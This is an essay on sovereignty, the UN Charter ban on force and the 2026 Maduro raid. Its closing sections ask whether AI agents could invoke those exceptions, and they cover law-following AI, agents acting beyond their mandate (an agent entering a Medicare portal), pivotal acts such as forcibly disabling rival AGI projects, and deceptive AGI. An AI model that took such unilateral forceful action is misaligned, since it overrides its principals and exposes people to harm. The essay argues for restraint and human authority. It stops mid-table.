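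Stephen Krasner, in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), argued that rulers mainly want to stay in power and follow international principles only when it suits them. He called the result "organized hypocrisy", meaning long-standing norms that states often violate. The idea, which he took from the Swedish organisation scholar Nils Brunsson, is that leaders who answer to several audiences tend to tell one what it wants to hear while doing what another wants.

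Krasner contrasts two ways governments decide how to act. Under a logic of consequences, a government asks what it would gain by, for example, installing a friendlier leader next door. Under a logic of appropriateness, it asks what a state that accepts non-intervention ought to do. He thinks states usually follow the logic of consequences in dealing with each other, because some are much stronger than others and no authority stands above them. Norms also conflict. During a massacre abroad, a government that has endorsed both human rights and non-intervention will compromise one of them whether or not it intervenes.

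He also separates four meanings of sovereignty:

- **Interdependence sovereignty** is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as money, people and diseases.
- **Domestic sovereignty** is the authority that rules inside the state, and how effectively it does so.
- **Westphalian sovereignty** is freedom from outside authority within the state's territory. Krasner later called it Vattelian, after the jurist Emer de Vattel.
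- **International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states as an independent country that can make treaties.

A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. Somalia's government had collapsed by the late 1990s, but no outside power was running the country. Poland had full recognition during the Cold War, yet for a time its defence minister was a Soviet marshal. Krasner found that leaders have usually honoured international legal sovereignty (recognition by other states) but have been much readier to violate Westphalian sovereignty (freedom from outside control).

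Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, describes four routes by which states depart from Westphalian sovereignty. They differ in whether anyone ends up worse off and whether one side's conduct depends on the other's:

| Route | Is anyone worse off? | Does it depend on what the other side does? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | No | No | European states let a human rights court make rulings that bind them |
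| Contract | No | Yes | Greece, bankrupt after a war in 1897, gave a foreign commission control of some revenues to obtain new loans |
| Coercion | Yes | Yes | Britain used sanctions from 1972 to 1979 to try to force out Idi Amin in Uganda |
| Imposition | Yes | No | Britain, France and Russia chose Greece's first king in 1832 |

Foreigners could play a large role in a state's finances. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire let its creditors collect some of its taxes, and by 1912 the creditors' administration had more than 8,000 employees.

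But a state that signs a convention or a contract has consented, so most of these arrangements are legal. They depart from an ideal of complete independence that few governments have ever wanted. Coercion and imposition are better evidence that states break the rules on intervention, although a contract can come close to coercion when the borrower is as desperate as Greece was.

Krasner acknowledges that he chose many of his cases because they were violations, so they can't show how common violations are. For a fairer sample, he examined the major peace settlements since 1648 and found that every one departed from the model. That sample is also biased, because winners can most easily dictate terms at the end of a major war. It would also exclude a country whose neighbours had left it alone for fifty years.

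*Recognition*, an article that revisits organized hypocrisy, gives three reasons why such a norm would last. The rules are focal points, meaning that each government can expect the others to start from them. They generally suit political leaders, and replacing them could be prohibitively difficult. A president who interferes in a neighbour's politics still wants other states to recognise his own government and border, so he has little reason to campaign against the rule he is breaking.

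### What the treaties of 1648 did

"Westphalian" refers to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Many textbooks treat it as the origin of the sovereign state, a history that Osiander (2001) argues is largely imaginary in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*. German princes already had wide authority over their lands before the war, and afterwards they still belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union with its own courts and assembly.

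The terms of the peace support him. Sweden received land on the Baltic coast as fiefs of the Empire, so its monarch held it under the emperor. The peace also restricted how rulers could treat their own subjects in matters of religion, which is close to the opposite of non-intervention. Catholics in Lutheran states and Lutherans in Catholic ones gained the right to worship at home, and five mixed cities had to allow both faiths.

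According to Krasner, the principle that rulers should stay out of each other's domestic affairs came from Vattel and the German philosopher Christian Wolff in the eighteenth century. Latin American governments championed it in the nineteenth century because they were weak, and the United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, found that the term "Westphalian system" began to stand for sovereignty, territory and non-intervention only in the late 1960s.

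Some scholars still give 1648 more weight. Daniel Philpott, an American political scientist, argued in 2000 that states became the main form of government in Europe after the Peace of Westphalia. That may be true even though the treaties didn't establish a rule of non-intervention. But it doesn't show that states respected borders for a long period, as people assume when they say an old order is breaking down. In *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?* (2001), his review of Krasner's book, Philpott reads the book as arguing that sovereignty was never stable, rather than that it is now eroding.

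### How often do states take land?

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that states had become much less likely to change borders by force. Land changed hands in about 80 per cent of wars between states over territory from 1648 to 1945, but in 12 of 40 such conflicts (30 per cent) from 1946 to 2000. He found no major successful seizure of territory after 1976, and he attributed much of the decline to a norm of territorial integrity.

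Tanisha Fazal, another American political scientist, counts the deaths of states. In her data, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, but violent state deaths became very rare after 1945. Her measure mainly tracks whether states survive, rather than whether their borders change. Fazal (2022) explains in *The Return of Conquest?* that the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq count as violent deaths, although the United States took no land. Russia's seizure of Crimea doesn't count, because Ukraine survived.

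In *The Internationalists* (2017), the American law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro count successful conquests between 1816 and 2014 and measure the land taken:

| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Land taken per year | 295,486 km² | 14,950 km² |
| Chance that an average state loses land in a given year | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The average state's risk of conquest fell from about once in 75 years to about once in 590. The risk fell more than the number of conquests did because there were more states after 1948. The average conquest also shrank, from about 244,000 km² in the first period to about 57,500 km² in the second.

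Hathaway and Shapiro attribute the change to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. They note that most of the land seized after the pact went back to its former owners at the end of the Second World War, although the Soviet Union kept large gains. But nuclear weapons, American alliances and the end of colonial expansion came in the same decades, and the figures don't distinguish their effects from the law's. The idea that states should limit conquest also predates the pact. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) studies how nineteenth-century imperial powers held back from conquest, and challenges the view that the norm is a product of the post-war order.

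### Smaller seizures

Dan Altman, an American political scientist, collected data on successful and failed attempts to seize territory of any size. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he agrees that attempts to conquer entire states declined, but finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary of his new book, puts the total at 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024.

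Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now they more often seize a small area first and try to avoid a war, a strategy called the fait accompli. They tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. In 1995, for example, the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, which was uninhabited and which both countries claimed. The Philippines protested but did not fight, and China stayed.

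The gamble can fail. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, when they had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in ten weeks. Altman finds that such miscalculations caused many of the wars since 1945.

The four counts can all be right, because they measure different things:

| Dataset | What it counts | How it treats a small seizure like Mischief Reef |
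|---|---|---|
| Zacher | Wars over territory, and whether land changed hands | Leaves it out, because there was no war |
| Fazal | States that lose control of their foreign policy | Leaves it out, because the state survived |
| Hathaway and Shapiro | Successful conquests and their area | Adds almost nothing to the area, even if it counts |
| Altman | Attempts to seize territory of any size | Counts it in full |

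Altman argues that the risk of war restrains states more than respect for borders does. If a norm against taking territory were the main restraint, small seizures should have declined too, but seizures of nearly empty, undefended places have not. A defender of the norm could answer that it still protects provinces and capitals, where much more is at stake. But fear of war explains both why states stopped taking provinces and why they kept taking reefs, so Altman's explanation fits the evidence better.

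O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also doubts that a territorial norm is the main cause of the decline in conquest. Declarations of war and peace treaties have declined too, and other states often refuse to recognise what a war has changed. He traces all of this to the belief that war itself is illegitimate. A government that can't admit to fighting a war of conquest has no reason to declare one and will struggle to get a treaty that confirms its gains.

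### Ukraine and the events of 2025 and 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is an exception to this pattern, because it was an open war for control of a country of about 40 million people. Russia failed to take Kyiv, but that September it declared four Ukrainian regions annexed, including areas it didn't control. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexation by 143 votes to 5.

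RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be tempted to follow Russia's example if it keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other states recognise the transfer. That risk grew in November 2025, when an American draft peace plan proposed recognising Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as "de facto" Russian, which would have accepted Russia's control without granting it legal title. The United States had already gone further elsewhere, recognising Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. Yet it had done more than any other country to promote the norm against conquest, according to *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*.

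Most of the major cross-border attacks of 2025 and 2026, including those on Iran, targeted leaders, weapons or armed groups rather than land. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial, but Venezuela's borders did not change. That month President Trump tried to acquire Greenland from Denmark by threatening European allies with tariffs, then dropped the threat and said he would not use force. Maduro's capture supports Krasner's finding that powerful states respect a country's legal existence more than its freedom from interference. The Greenland threat was an attempt to gain territory by coercion, which makes it harder to treat conquest as a thing of the past.

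### Is a rule empty if states lie about breaking it?

States that violate borders usually offer a legal excuse. In August 1990 Iraq first claimed that Kuwaiti revolutionaries had invited its army, and annexed Kuwait a few days later. Russia held a referendum in Crimea while its troops occupied the region. A sceptic might conclude that any government can evade the rule by inventing an excuse. Others might conclude that a government that goes to this trouble expects open conquest to have consequences. Excuses can also affect the law, because other states may accept or reject them.

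The excuses states give for invading are weak evidence on their own for either reading, because rulers gave them even before conquest was banned. Hathaway and Shapiro describe the manifestos that rulers published to justify their wars when international law still allowed conquest. Sweden published one in 1630, when it entered the Thirty Years' War. The ban changed what a conqueror could legally gain. Sweden's gains became lawful once the defeated emperor signed them away in 1648. Under modern law, a treaty that a state signs because of unlawful force is void, so Russia could not gain title to Donetsk by forcing Ukraine to sign one.

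Other states' responses to a violation are a better test of the rule than the violator's excuses, and they vary widely. Iraq lost Kuwait because a large coalition was willing to fight for it. No comparable coalition has formed to recover Crimea from Russia, a nuclear power, though most governments still refuse to recognise the annexation. The rule therefore has some force, but it protects a state's legal claim to its land much more reliably than its control of that land.

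## How do exceptions to the ban on force widen?

How much borders protect a state also depends on which crossings count as lawful, and this can change without an amendment to the UN Charter. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block an amendment, and states have never amended Article 2(4) or Article 51. In practice, exceptions to the ban on force widen through what states do, what they say about it and how other states respond.

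### From a breach to a rule

Suppose State A bombs a drug laboratory in State B without State B's consent. Nobody has attacked State A, so its government announces that any state may destroy drug laboratories abroad. The bombing is a breach of the ban on force. It could become a precedent for a new exception in five steps:

1. A state acts, and other states know about it. A raid that stays secret can't shape customary law.
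2. The state claims a legal right. It isn't enough for State A to say that the laboratory was a menace.
3. Other states react by endorsing the claim, protesting or saying nothing.
4. Other states do the same thing in similar situations and give the same legal reason.
5. States generally come to accept the practice as law.

The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out 16 conclusions by the International Law Commission on how to tell whether a customary rule has formed. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but no minimum duration is required. States' acceptance of the practice as law (opinio juris) need not be unanimous, but the Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* requires it to be broad and representative, with little or no objection.

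A state's statements count as practice, so a country with no air force can help block a new exception by protesting. The Commission gives particular weight to "specially affected" states, but says this does not mean powerful ones. A rule about bombing drug laboratories would affect the countries where the laboratories are located at least as much as those carrying out the strikes.

### When an excuse confirms the ban

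State A might instead claim, falsely, that State B's army had attacked it first. The ICJ said in paragraph 186 of its *Nicaragua* judgment that if a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, its defence tends to confirm the rule, whether or not the facts support it. By inventing an attack, State A accepts that it needed one to justify using force.

In paragraph 207 the court said that customary law may move toward a new right or an unprecedented exception if a state relies on it and other states share its view in principle.

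Many disputed claims fall between the two paragraphs. A government that bombs a distant threat and calls it "imminent" accepts that it must justify the attack as self-defence, but it also proposes a wider meaning of self-defence. Its excuse confirms that the ban exists but could narrow what the ban covers. Most of the pressure on the ban has come from governments stretching its exceptions, since they rarely deny the rule itself.

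Contradictory justifications for using force do less to change the law than consistent ones. In *State silence in international law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers, Azaria (2026) argues that a claim must be clear and consistent before other states' silence can count as acceptance. If a government gives several justifications, as American officials did for attacking Iran in February 2026, nobody can tell which one the silent states have accepted.

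### Why a peremptory rule is harder to change

States can usually agree to depart from customary law in their dealings with each other. Two neighbours could agree to give each other's diplomats less immunity than custom provides. They can't depart from a peremptory norm this way, so a treaty to invade a third country would be void. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can modify a peremptory norm only through a later norm of the same rank, which the international community of states as a whole must accept.

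Azaria therefore wants much stronger evidence for a new exception to the ban on force than for an ordinary change in customary law. She would look for clear and consistent claims from a broad and representative group of states, made in a debate open to every state, such as one in the General Assembly.

Lawyers disagree about whether the right of self-defence is peremptory, as the ban on force is. If only the ban is peremptory, states might be able to widen self-defence with less support than changing a peremptory rule requires. But each extension of self-defence narrows the ban, so it would be odd if the ban's peremptory status offered no protection against such extensions.

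### Franck and Henkin

In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that state practice had already killed the ban. He wrote that the Charter had relied on the great powers to keep the peace together, but the Cold War had divided them. Wars had changed as well. Foreign governments were backing rebels instead of sending armies across borders, which made it hard to tell who had attacked first, and nuclear weapons made it dangerous to wait to be attacked.

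Franck also blamed the superpowers for using regional organisations to excuse interventions in their own neighbourhoods. The United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 to prevent a communist government, and the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep its communist government in place. Each could cite the other's arguments to support its own.

Louis Henkin, another American international lawyer, replied in 1971 with *The Reports of the Death of Article 2(4) Are Greatly Exaggerated*. He objected that Franck had ignored the wars that didn't happen. Henkin accepted that nuclear deterrence had helped prevent wars, but a rule can influence governments without being their only reason to obey. He also pointed out that no government had declared the ban dead. He thought the ban was in serious trouble but could recover.

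Franck and Henkin were partly using different tests. Franck compared the rule with what states did, while Henkin also asked what states still accepted as law. Henkin's approach is closer to the Commission's 2018 conclusions, under which breaches don't end a rule if states still treat them as breaches. The later decline in conquest also lends him some support, though it may have other causes. But his argument is weaker if violators stop offering legal excuses. Franck declared the ban dead again after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though the United States had offered a legal excuse.

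### What silence proves

Lawyers who favour a new exception often argue that few governments protested when a state relied on it. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a Harvard Law School study, examines how strong this argument is. It catalogues more than 400 communications from 24 October 1945 to the end of 2018 in which states told the Security Council that they were using force in self-defence, an average of five or six a year.

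Lewis and colleagues found that most actions and legal positions in this field draw no public response from other governments or international bodies. If silence counted as acceptance, states would have accepted many claims, including the opposing claims of both sides in the same war. They recommend a strong presumption, which other evidence could rebut, that silence alone isn't acceptance.

Many governments may not know there is anything to answer, because the UN doesn't routinely tell all its members about these communications. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, a summary of the study, adds that writers who rely on silence usually do so to support a wider right to use force. Its examples include writing about Israel's raid on Entebbe and the bombing of the Islamic State group in Syria.

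The International Law Commission counts silence as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. In Azaria's ongoing anonymous survey, government lawyers gave conflicting answers on whether a state that is neither the attacker nor the victim should be expected to respond. She argues against expecting a response from every UN member, because that would make the ban easier to erode. A small foreign ministry can't answer every letter, and it may not want to offend a powerful ally. But she warns that international courts have rarely accepted such reasons for silence, so a government that never objects takes a risk.

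### Kosovo, Georgia and Crimea

States can also reuse an argument for one crossing to justify the next, even if the argument never becomes law. When Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, nine years after NATO's bombing, the United States and many European governments recognised it and called it a special case that set no precedent. Russia, which had opposed both the bombing and the declaration, warned that other separatists would follow.

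Six months later Russia fought Georgia and recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent. President Dmitry Medvedev argued that after Kosovo nobody could tell the people of these regions that independence was only for others. Russian officials also accused Georgia of genocide, which echoed NATO's humanitarian argument. They first claimed about 2,000 civilian deaths in South Ossetia, but Russian investigators later counted 162. The European Union's inquiry into the war concluded that Russia could not use humanitarian intervention as a justification, because it had always rejected that justification for the bombing of Yugoslavia.

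Crimea's parliament cited Kosovo in its declaration of independence in March 2014, when Russian troops already controlled the peninsula. A week later President Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament that Western governments had created this precedent "with their own hands". Both Putin and the Crimean parliament relied on a 2010 advisory opinion in which the ICJ found that Kosovo's declaration had not violated international law. But no state had annexed Kosovo, and the court had not decided whether Kosovo had a right to secede. The court had also noted that a declaration can be illegal if it is connected with an unlawful use of force.

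Russia was accusing the West of a double standard, which is different from claiming a legal right. To turn Kosovo into a precedent for a new exception, Russia would have had to say that NATO's bombing was lawful, which it never did. It still doesn't recognise Kosovo. Under the Commission's conclusions, inconsistent practice of this kind may carry less weight.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 141 of the UN's 193 members voted to deplore it as aggression in violation of Article 2(4) (O'Connell, 2025). Five voted against and 35 abstained. Russia had used the Kosovo precedent to embarrass its critics, but it had not persuaded most governments that its wars were legal.

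### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* reports that the operation took less than 30 minutes. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people died. Prosecutors charged Maduro with conspiring to commit narco-terrorism and import cocaine, and with weapons offences.

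The United States had been attacking suspected drug boats for months, killing at least 115 people in 35 strikes. In October 2025 it told the Security Council that the actions of drug cartels amounted to an armed attack. It could have extended that claim to Maduro, whom it accused of leading a cartel. That would at least have been a claim of self-defence, though a very weak one, because drug trafficking isn't an armed attack.

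American officials instead described the raid as law enforcement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American personnel had arrested Maduro to stand trial, and that the bombing protected those carrying out the warrant. But a state may not make arrests in another country without that country's consent. After Israeli agents abducted the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation, and the United States supported the resolution. In 1989 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that arrests abroad without consent had no legal justification except self-defence.

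Calling the raid an arrest doesn't take it outside Article 2(4) either. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The U.S. Strikes Against Venezuela and the Credibility of the Anti-Aggression Norm* (2026), Khachatryan explains that whether the rules on force apply depends on what a state does, not on how it labels the act. If a domestic warrant were enough, any government could make an invasion lawful by first charging the leader it wanted to remove. Russia put Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on a wanted list in 2024.

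Customary law also protects a serving head of state from arrest by other countries. The United States could reply that it did not recognise Maduro as president, but Just Security argues that refusing to recognise a leader does not remove his immunity. The raid's illegality is unlikely to free him. According to Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026), American courts will try a defendant however he was brought before them.

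### Did Venezuela consent?

*Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal* (Kontorovich, 2026) offers a better legal argument than the government did. Eugene Kontorovich, a scholar at the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, bases it on consent. Since the Biden administration, the United States had regarded the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, as the winner of Venezuela's 2024 election. After the raid, González called these "decisive hours" and said he was ready to help rebuild the nation. He also shared a message from another opposition leader, María Corina Machado, who said that freedom had arrived. Kontorovich thinks this could count as consent.

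Kontorovich accepts that such an argument can be abused. Russia used a similar one in Crimea, when it relied on a request from Ukraine's ousted president, Viktor Yanukovych. Kontorovich answers that international law lets each state decide which foreign governments to recognise. He adds that the United States can't have refused to recognise Maduro merely to excuse the raid, because the Biden administration also refused to recognise him and wasn't planning an attack.

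The usual rule is that the government in effective control of a country speaks for it, even if it stole an election. Maduro's government had that control and did not consent. González's statement also came after the raid and contained no invitation. The Trump administration further weakened the argument by dealing with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who had become interim president, instead of installing González.

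Kontorovich also cites the American intervention in Haiti on behalf of its deposed president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. He dates it to 1991, the year of the coup, but it took place in 1994, after the Security Council authorised it. The intervention is therefore a weak precedent for a state that acts on an exiled leader's wishes alone.

The argument could have mattered more if the United States had adopted it. Under the 2018 conclusions, only states, and in some cases international organisations, create the practice that forms customary law, so an excuse suggested by a scholar doesn't count as a government's legal claim.

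### The Security Council and the reactions

The Security Council held an emergency meeting within days. Several members and a representative of the Non-Aligned Movement called the operation a violation of the Charter. According to Chatham House, South Africa and other non-Western states gave the most detailed legal analyses. Russia defended the ban on force while its army was occupying part of Ukraine. Britain and some other governments criticised Maduro's record and affirmed international law in general terms, without saying whether the United States had broken it. The UN Secretary-General called the raid a "dangerous precedent".

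Alexianu (2026) observes in *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition on the Use of Force?* that the United States didn't try to justify the raid under the Charter in its statement to the Council. It didn't report an act of self-defence either. Its ambassador briefly mentioned Article 51 in a television interview, but Rubio still described the raid as law enforcement at a Senate hearing on 28 January.

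Alexianu, an American-trained international lawyer, cites a compilation of reactions to the raid in Venezuela in which 119 states (about 63% of the total) were critical, 46 states or organisations were mixed or neutral, and 25 states were supportive. None of the supporters argued that the raid was legal. The Greek prime minister said it was "not the time to comment on the legality", and Canada welcomed the chance for democracy in Venezuela while asking everyone to respect international law.

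### Has the law changed?

Alexianu considered whether the raid was a breach that left the ban as it was, created a new exception, or showed that the ban is disappearing through disuse, which lawyers call desuetude. Two months after the raid, he concluded that it was a breach. Because the United States made no legal claim, other states had no new exception to accept. He also considered whether "law enforcement" might be an implied claim to one, but found far less support than it would need, even under the lower standard for rules that aren't peremptory.

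The evidence for a new exception would have to look very different:

| Step | The Venezuela raid | What would suggest a new exception |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A public military operation | The same |
| Legal claim | None under the Charter | An official claim that states may seize indicted leaders by force |
| Reactions | 119 critical, 25 supportive, none defending its legality | Many states from different regions calling it lawful |
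| Repetition | No similar raid in Alexianu's March 2026 analysis | Other states carrying out such raids and making the same claim |
| Acceptance as law | None | Little objection, and agreement in a forum open to all states |

The missing legal claim also hurt the ban. The United States didn't offer even the kind of excuse that would have helped to confirm it, so the ban's only support came from the states that objected. Alexianu thinks the written law survived intact, but worries about whether it will still influence what governments do.

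Desuetude would require more than a series of breaches by powerful states. Most governments would have to stop treating such attacks as illegal, or stop thinking that their illegality mattered. Azaria saw no evidence in March 2026 that the ban was close to this point. That month, Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said that the attack on Iran did not comply with international law, but that this "must be weighed against the principle of reality", as Just Security reports. This is a warning sign because he acknowledged that the ban still exists but treated a breach of it as something a government may accept.

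## Could an AI system legitimately rely on any of these exceptions?

International law gives these exceptions to states, and no AI system is a state. But governments and companies use AI systems, and some systems can act without waiting for instructions. Whether a system can rely on an exception therefore depends first on who it is acting for.

### For a state, for a company or for nobody

Suppose State B is firing missiles at State A, and an AI system that runs State A's air defences destroys the launchers in State B. State A has a right of self-defence, which it exercises through the system. The strike is lawful if it meets the usual conditions for self-defence, as it would be if an officer had fired, and State A must answer for any mistake. Article 51 doesn't require a person to make each judgement, so a government can probably delegate some of them in advance. This inference is safest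 for facts a machine can check, such as whether a missile is in flight.

A company can't claim self-defence under Article 51 or plead necessity under Article 25, because only states can. Suppose hackers in State B are robbing a bank in State A, and the bank's AI agent could break into the hackers' server and wipe it. As Just Security notes, international law doesn't bind companies, so the bank wouldn't breach Article 2(4), but it would probably commit a crime under State B's law. The agent may block the hackers on the bank's own network, and the bank can ask its government for help. If the government authorises the bank to attack the server, the attack may become an act of the state, and the state would then need its own justification.

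An agent may also act on its own judgement, as OpenAI's did when it entered Australia's Medicare portal. In a harder case, an agent that plans deliveries for an aid charity finds messages showing that a militia abroad will attack a village at dawn, and it could disable the militia's radios. Most states reject a right of humanitarian intervention even for themselves, and an AI system cannot hold a right because it has no legal personality. The agent therefore has no exception to rely on. Its developers still have to decide whether to build a system that would act anyway.

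### Systems that can only refuse

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as saying that an AI agent should reject illegal actions even when they would serve its principals, the people it works for. The proposal is modeled on the law governing human agents, under which an employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders has still broken the law. This stops employers from profiting by harming others through their staff.

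*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to agents that states deploy. Such an agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the government had designated. Before acting, it would look for treaty terms that its goal or plan might breach and consider their plausible readings. If the text was unclear, it might consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal. It would then estimate how likely the act was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was above an agreed level.

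The proposal responds to the danger of "henchmen", agents that are loyal but lawless. A soldier might refuse an illegal order, leak it to a newspaper or worry about prosecution, but a henchman wouldn't. It might also break a treaty without an order because it judged that this would help its government. Other governments couldn't easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume that its government had.

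Under both proposals, the law can prohibit an agent from acting but never gives it goals to pursue. The charity's agent would not disable the radios if doing so was illegal, however many lives were at stake.

An agent still needs a view about the exceptions to decide when to refuse. If a government orders a strike and calls it self-defence, the agent has to decide whether Article 51 covers it. If it ignored the exceptions, it would refuse to help a country repel an invasion. But an agent that always took its government's word would have helped Russia invade Georgia, which Russia also called self-defence.

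*Treaty-Following AI* concentrates on new treaties about AI and leaves customary law to later work. That is a large gap here, because the plea of necessity and the disputed rights to rescue nationals and to attack armed groups abroad all depend on custom. Current models also seem weak at finding customary rules. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the international lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying custom and give plausible answers. Further questioning showed that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profits, instead of examining what states had done and said.

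Models do better at some other legal tasks. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest for law students, and the arguments received average to superior scores. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the substantive analysis deficient, and that analysis is what an agent would most need when deciding whether to join an attack.

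### Pivotal acts

Some people in AI safety have argued that a catastrophe could justify a "pivotal act", a single drastic intervention large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. The usual example is using the first safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to shut down every other AGI project by force.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that one careful developer can't make the world safe just by building a safe system, because he expected five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first actor gaining that ability. He thought anything strong enough to stop them would itself be dangerous. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI, though he said he wasn't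 advocating this and only meant to show how much power the task would need. He also wrote that he would accept a system that could do such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, because he thought everyone would otherwise die.

Critch, whose work on boundaries began this discussion, rejected such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that some project would probably build an unsafe AGI if allowed to. But he denied that the first developer should attack the others, and said it could instead show its system's abilities to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation.

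Critch described burning the world's GPUs as "violating private property laws and state boundaries". He also thought that a laboratory's intention to carry out such an act would do harm before it acted. Rival developers would hear about the plan from departing staff, fear an attack and take more risks to finish first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and he warned in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that they might use the same reasoning against their employer.

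He still thought humanity should develop tools to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, including one caused by "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely", but he objected to AGI developers planning to build those tools. He preferred a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each do part of the work. Some might design devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running a rogue AI, and others might install them on their own territory.

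Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. His objection is strong if the devices have to operate in a country that hasn't agreed to them, because sharing the work among ten states doesn't replace that country's consent. Another commenter pointed out that a false alarm could mean firing a missile into Russia or China.

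Much of the disagreement is about whether governments can be persuaded in time. One commenter wrote that supporters of pivotal acts mostly expect institutions to ignore the danger, so telling them that shutdowns are the UN's job doesn't help. MIRI has since tried to persuade governments, and its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes nuclear agreements as a model. Those agreements are an encouraging example of what rival states can agree on, but negotiations can be slow. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years to negotiate.

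The legal precedents count against pivotal acts. A government that destroyed foreign data centres would have no better claim to self-defence than one carrying out preventive sabotage, and the plea of necessity probably couldn't excuse its use of force. The plea is also unavailable to a state that contributed substantially to the emergency. Companies can't invoke the plea, but if a similar condition applied to them, a laboratory that had raced to build AGI first would struggle to meet it.

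A defender could answer that nobody wrote these rules with extinction in mind. The moral argument resembles the one for killing Hitler in 1940. The commenter who raised that example on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* also doubted that any finite list of prohibitions could keep humanity safe. Davidad has also favoured the goal to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which goes beyond restraint. An agent with that goal would have a reason to disable the militia's radios. But davidad noted in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that an overzealous protector might stop a surgeon from operating on a consenting patient. He hoped that "boundary protocols" would allow for consent, but didn't yet see how to write them mathematically.

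It is hard to deny that some catastrophe could justify crossing a border. But someone has to recognise the catastrophe beforehand, and when real ones are rare, even a good warning system gives mostly false alarms. If humanity's survival is at stake, a small probability may seem enough to justify acting. Every laboratory and every AI system could reason the same way from its own estimate, and those that overestimated the danger would act first. Critch adds that the AGI recommending the act might be deceptive, in which case its warning would be very poor evidence for letting it act.

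### Acting under an authority that answers for it

An AI system might instead cross a border only when someone entitled to use an exception has ordered it to and will take responsibility for the result. *Treaty-Following AI* supports assigning responsibility this way. It argues that states should treat their AI agents' actions as their own under the Articles on State Responsibility, and that legal personality for the agents is unnecessary and possibly harmful. Critch's preference for a process shared among states and institutions supports leaving the decision to those entitled to use the exception.

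Under this approach, the charity's agent would send the messages it found to the charity's staff, who could warn the village, their government and the UN. If a government then disabled the radios, it would need its own legal justification.

An order isn't enough, because governments sometimes give unlawful ones. An American military AI agent that helped seize Maduro would have been acting under orders, but the United States offered no justification for the raid under the Charter. The system would therefore refuse to act unless an entitled authority had given the order and the system had confirmed for itself that the order was lawful.

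The authority must also use its own judgement. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials nearly approved a boarding because an AI-written report looked like ordinary intelligence. An official who approves a hundred requests an hour exercises little judgement.

The system will sometimes do nothing while people die, as the Security Council did in Rwanda. This is a serious drawback, but other people can still act if the system refuses, whereas a mistaken attack can start a war before anyone can correct the mistake.

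### The exceptions compared

The table assumes that the system works for a state. A system working for a company or on its own judgement would not be entitled to make any of the decisions listed. The last column is an inference from the rules, since no treaty or court has settled the question.

| Exception | What must be known | Who decides | Who reviews | What is owed afterwards | Could an AI system meet the conditions? |
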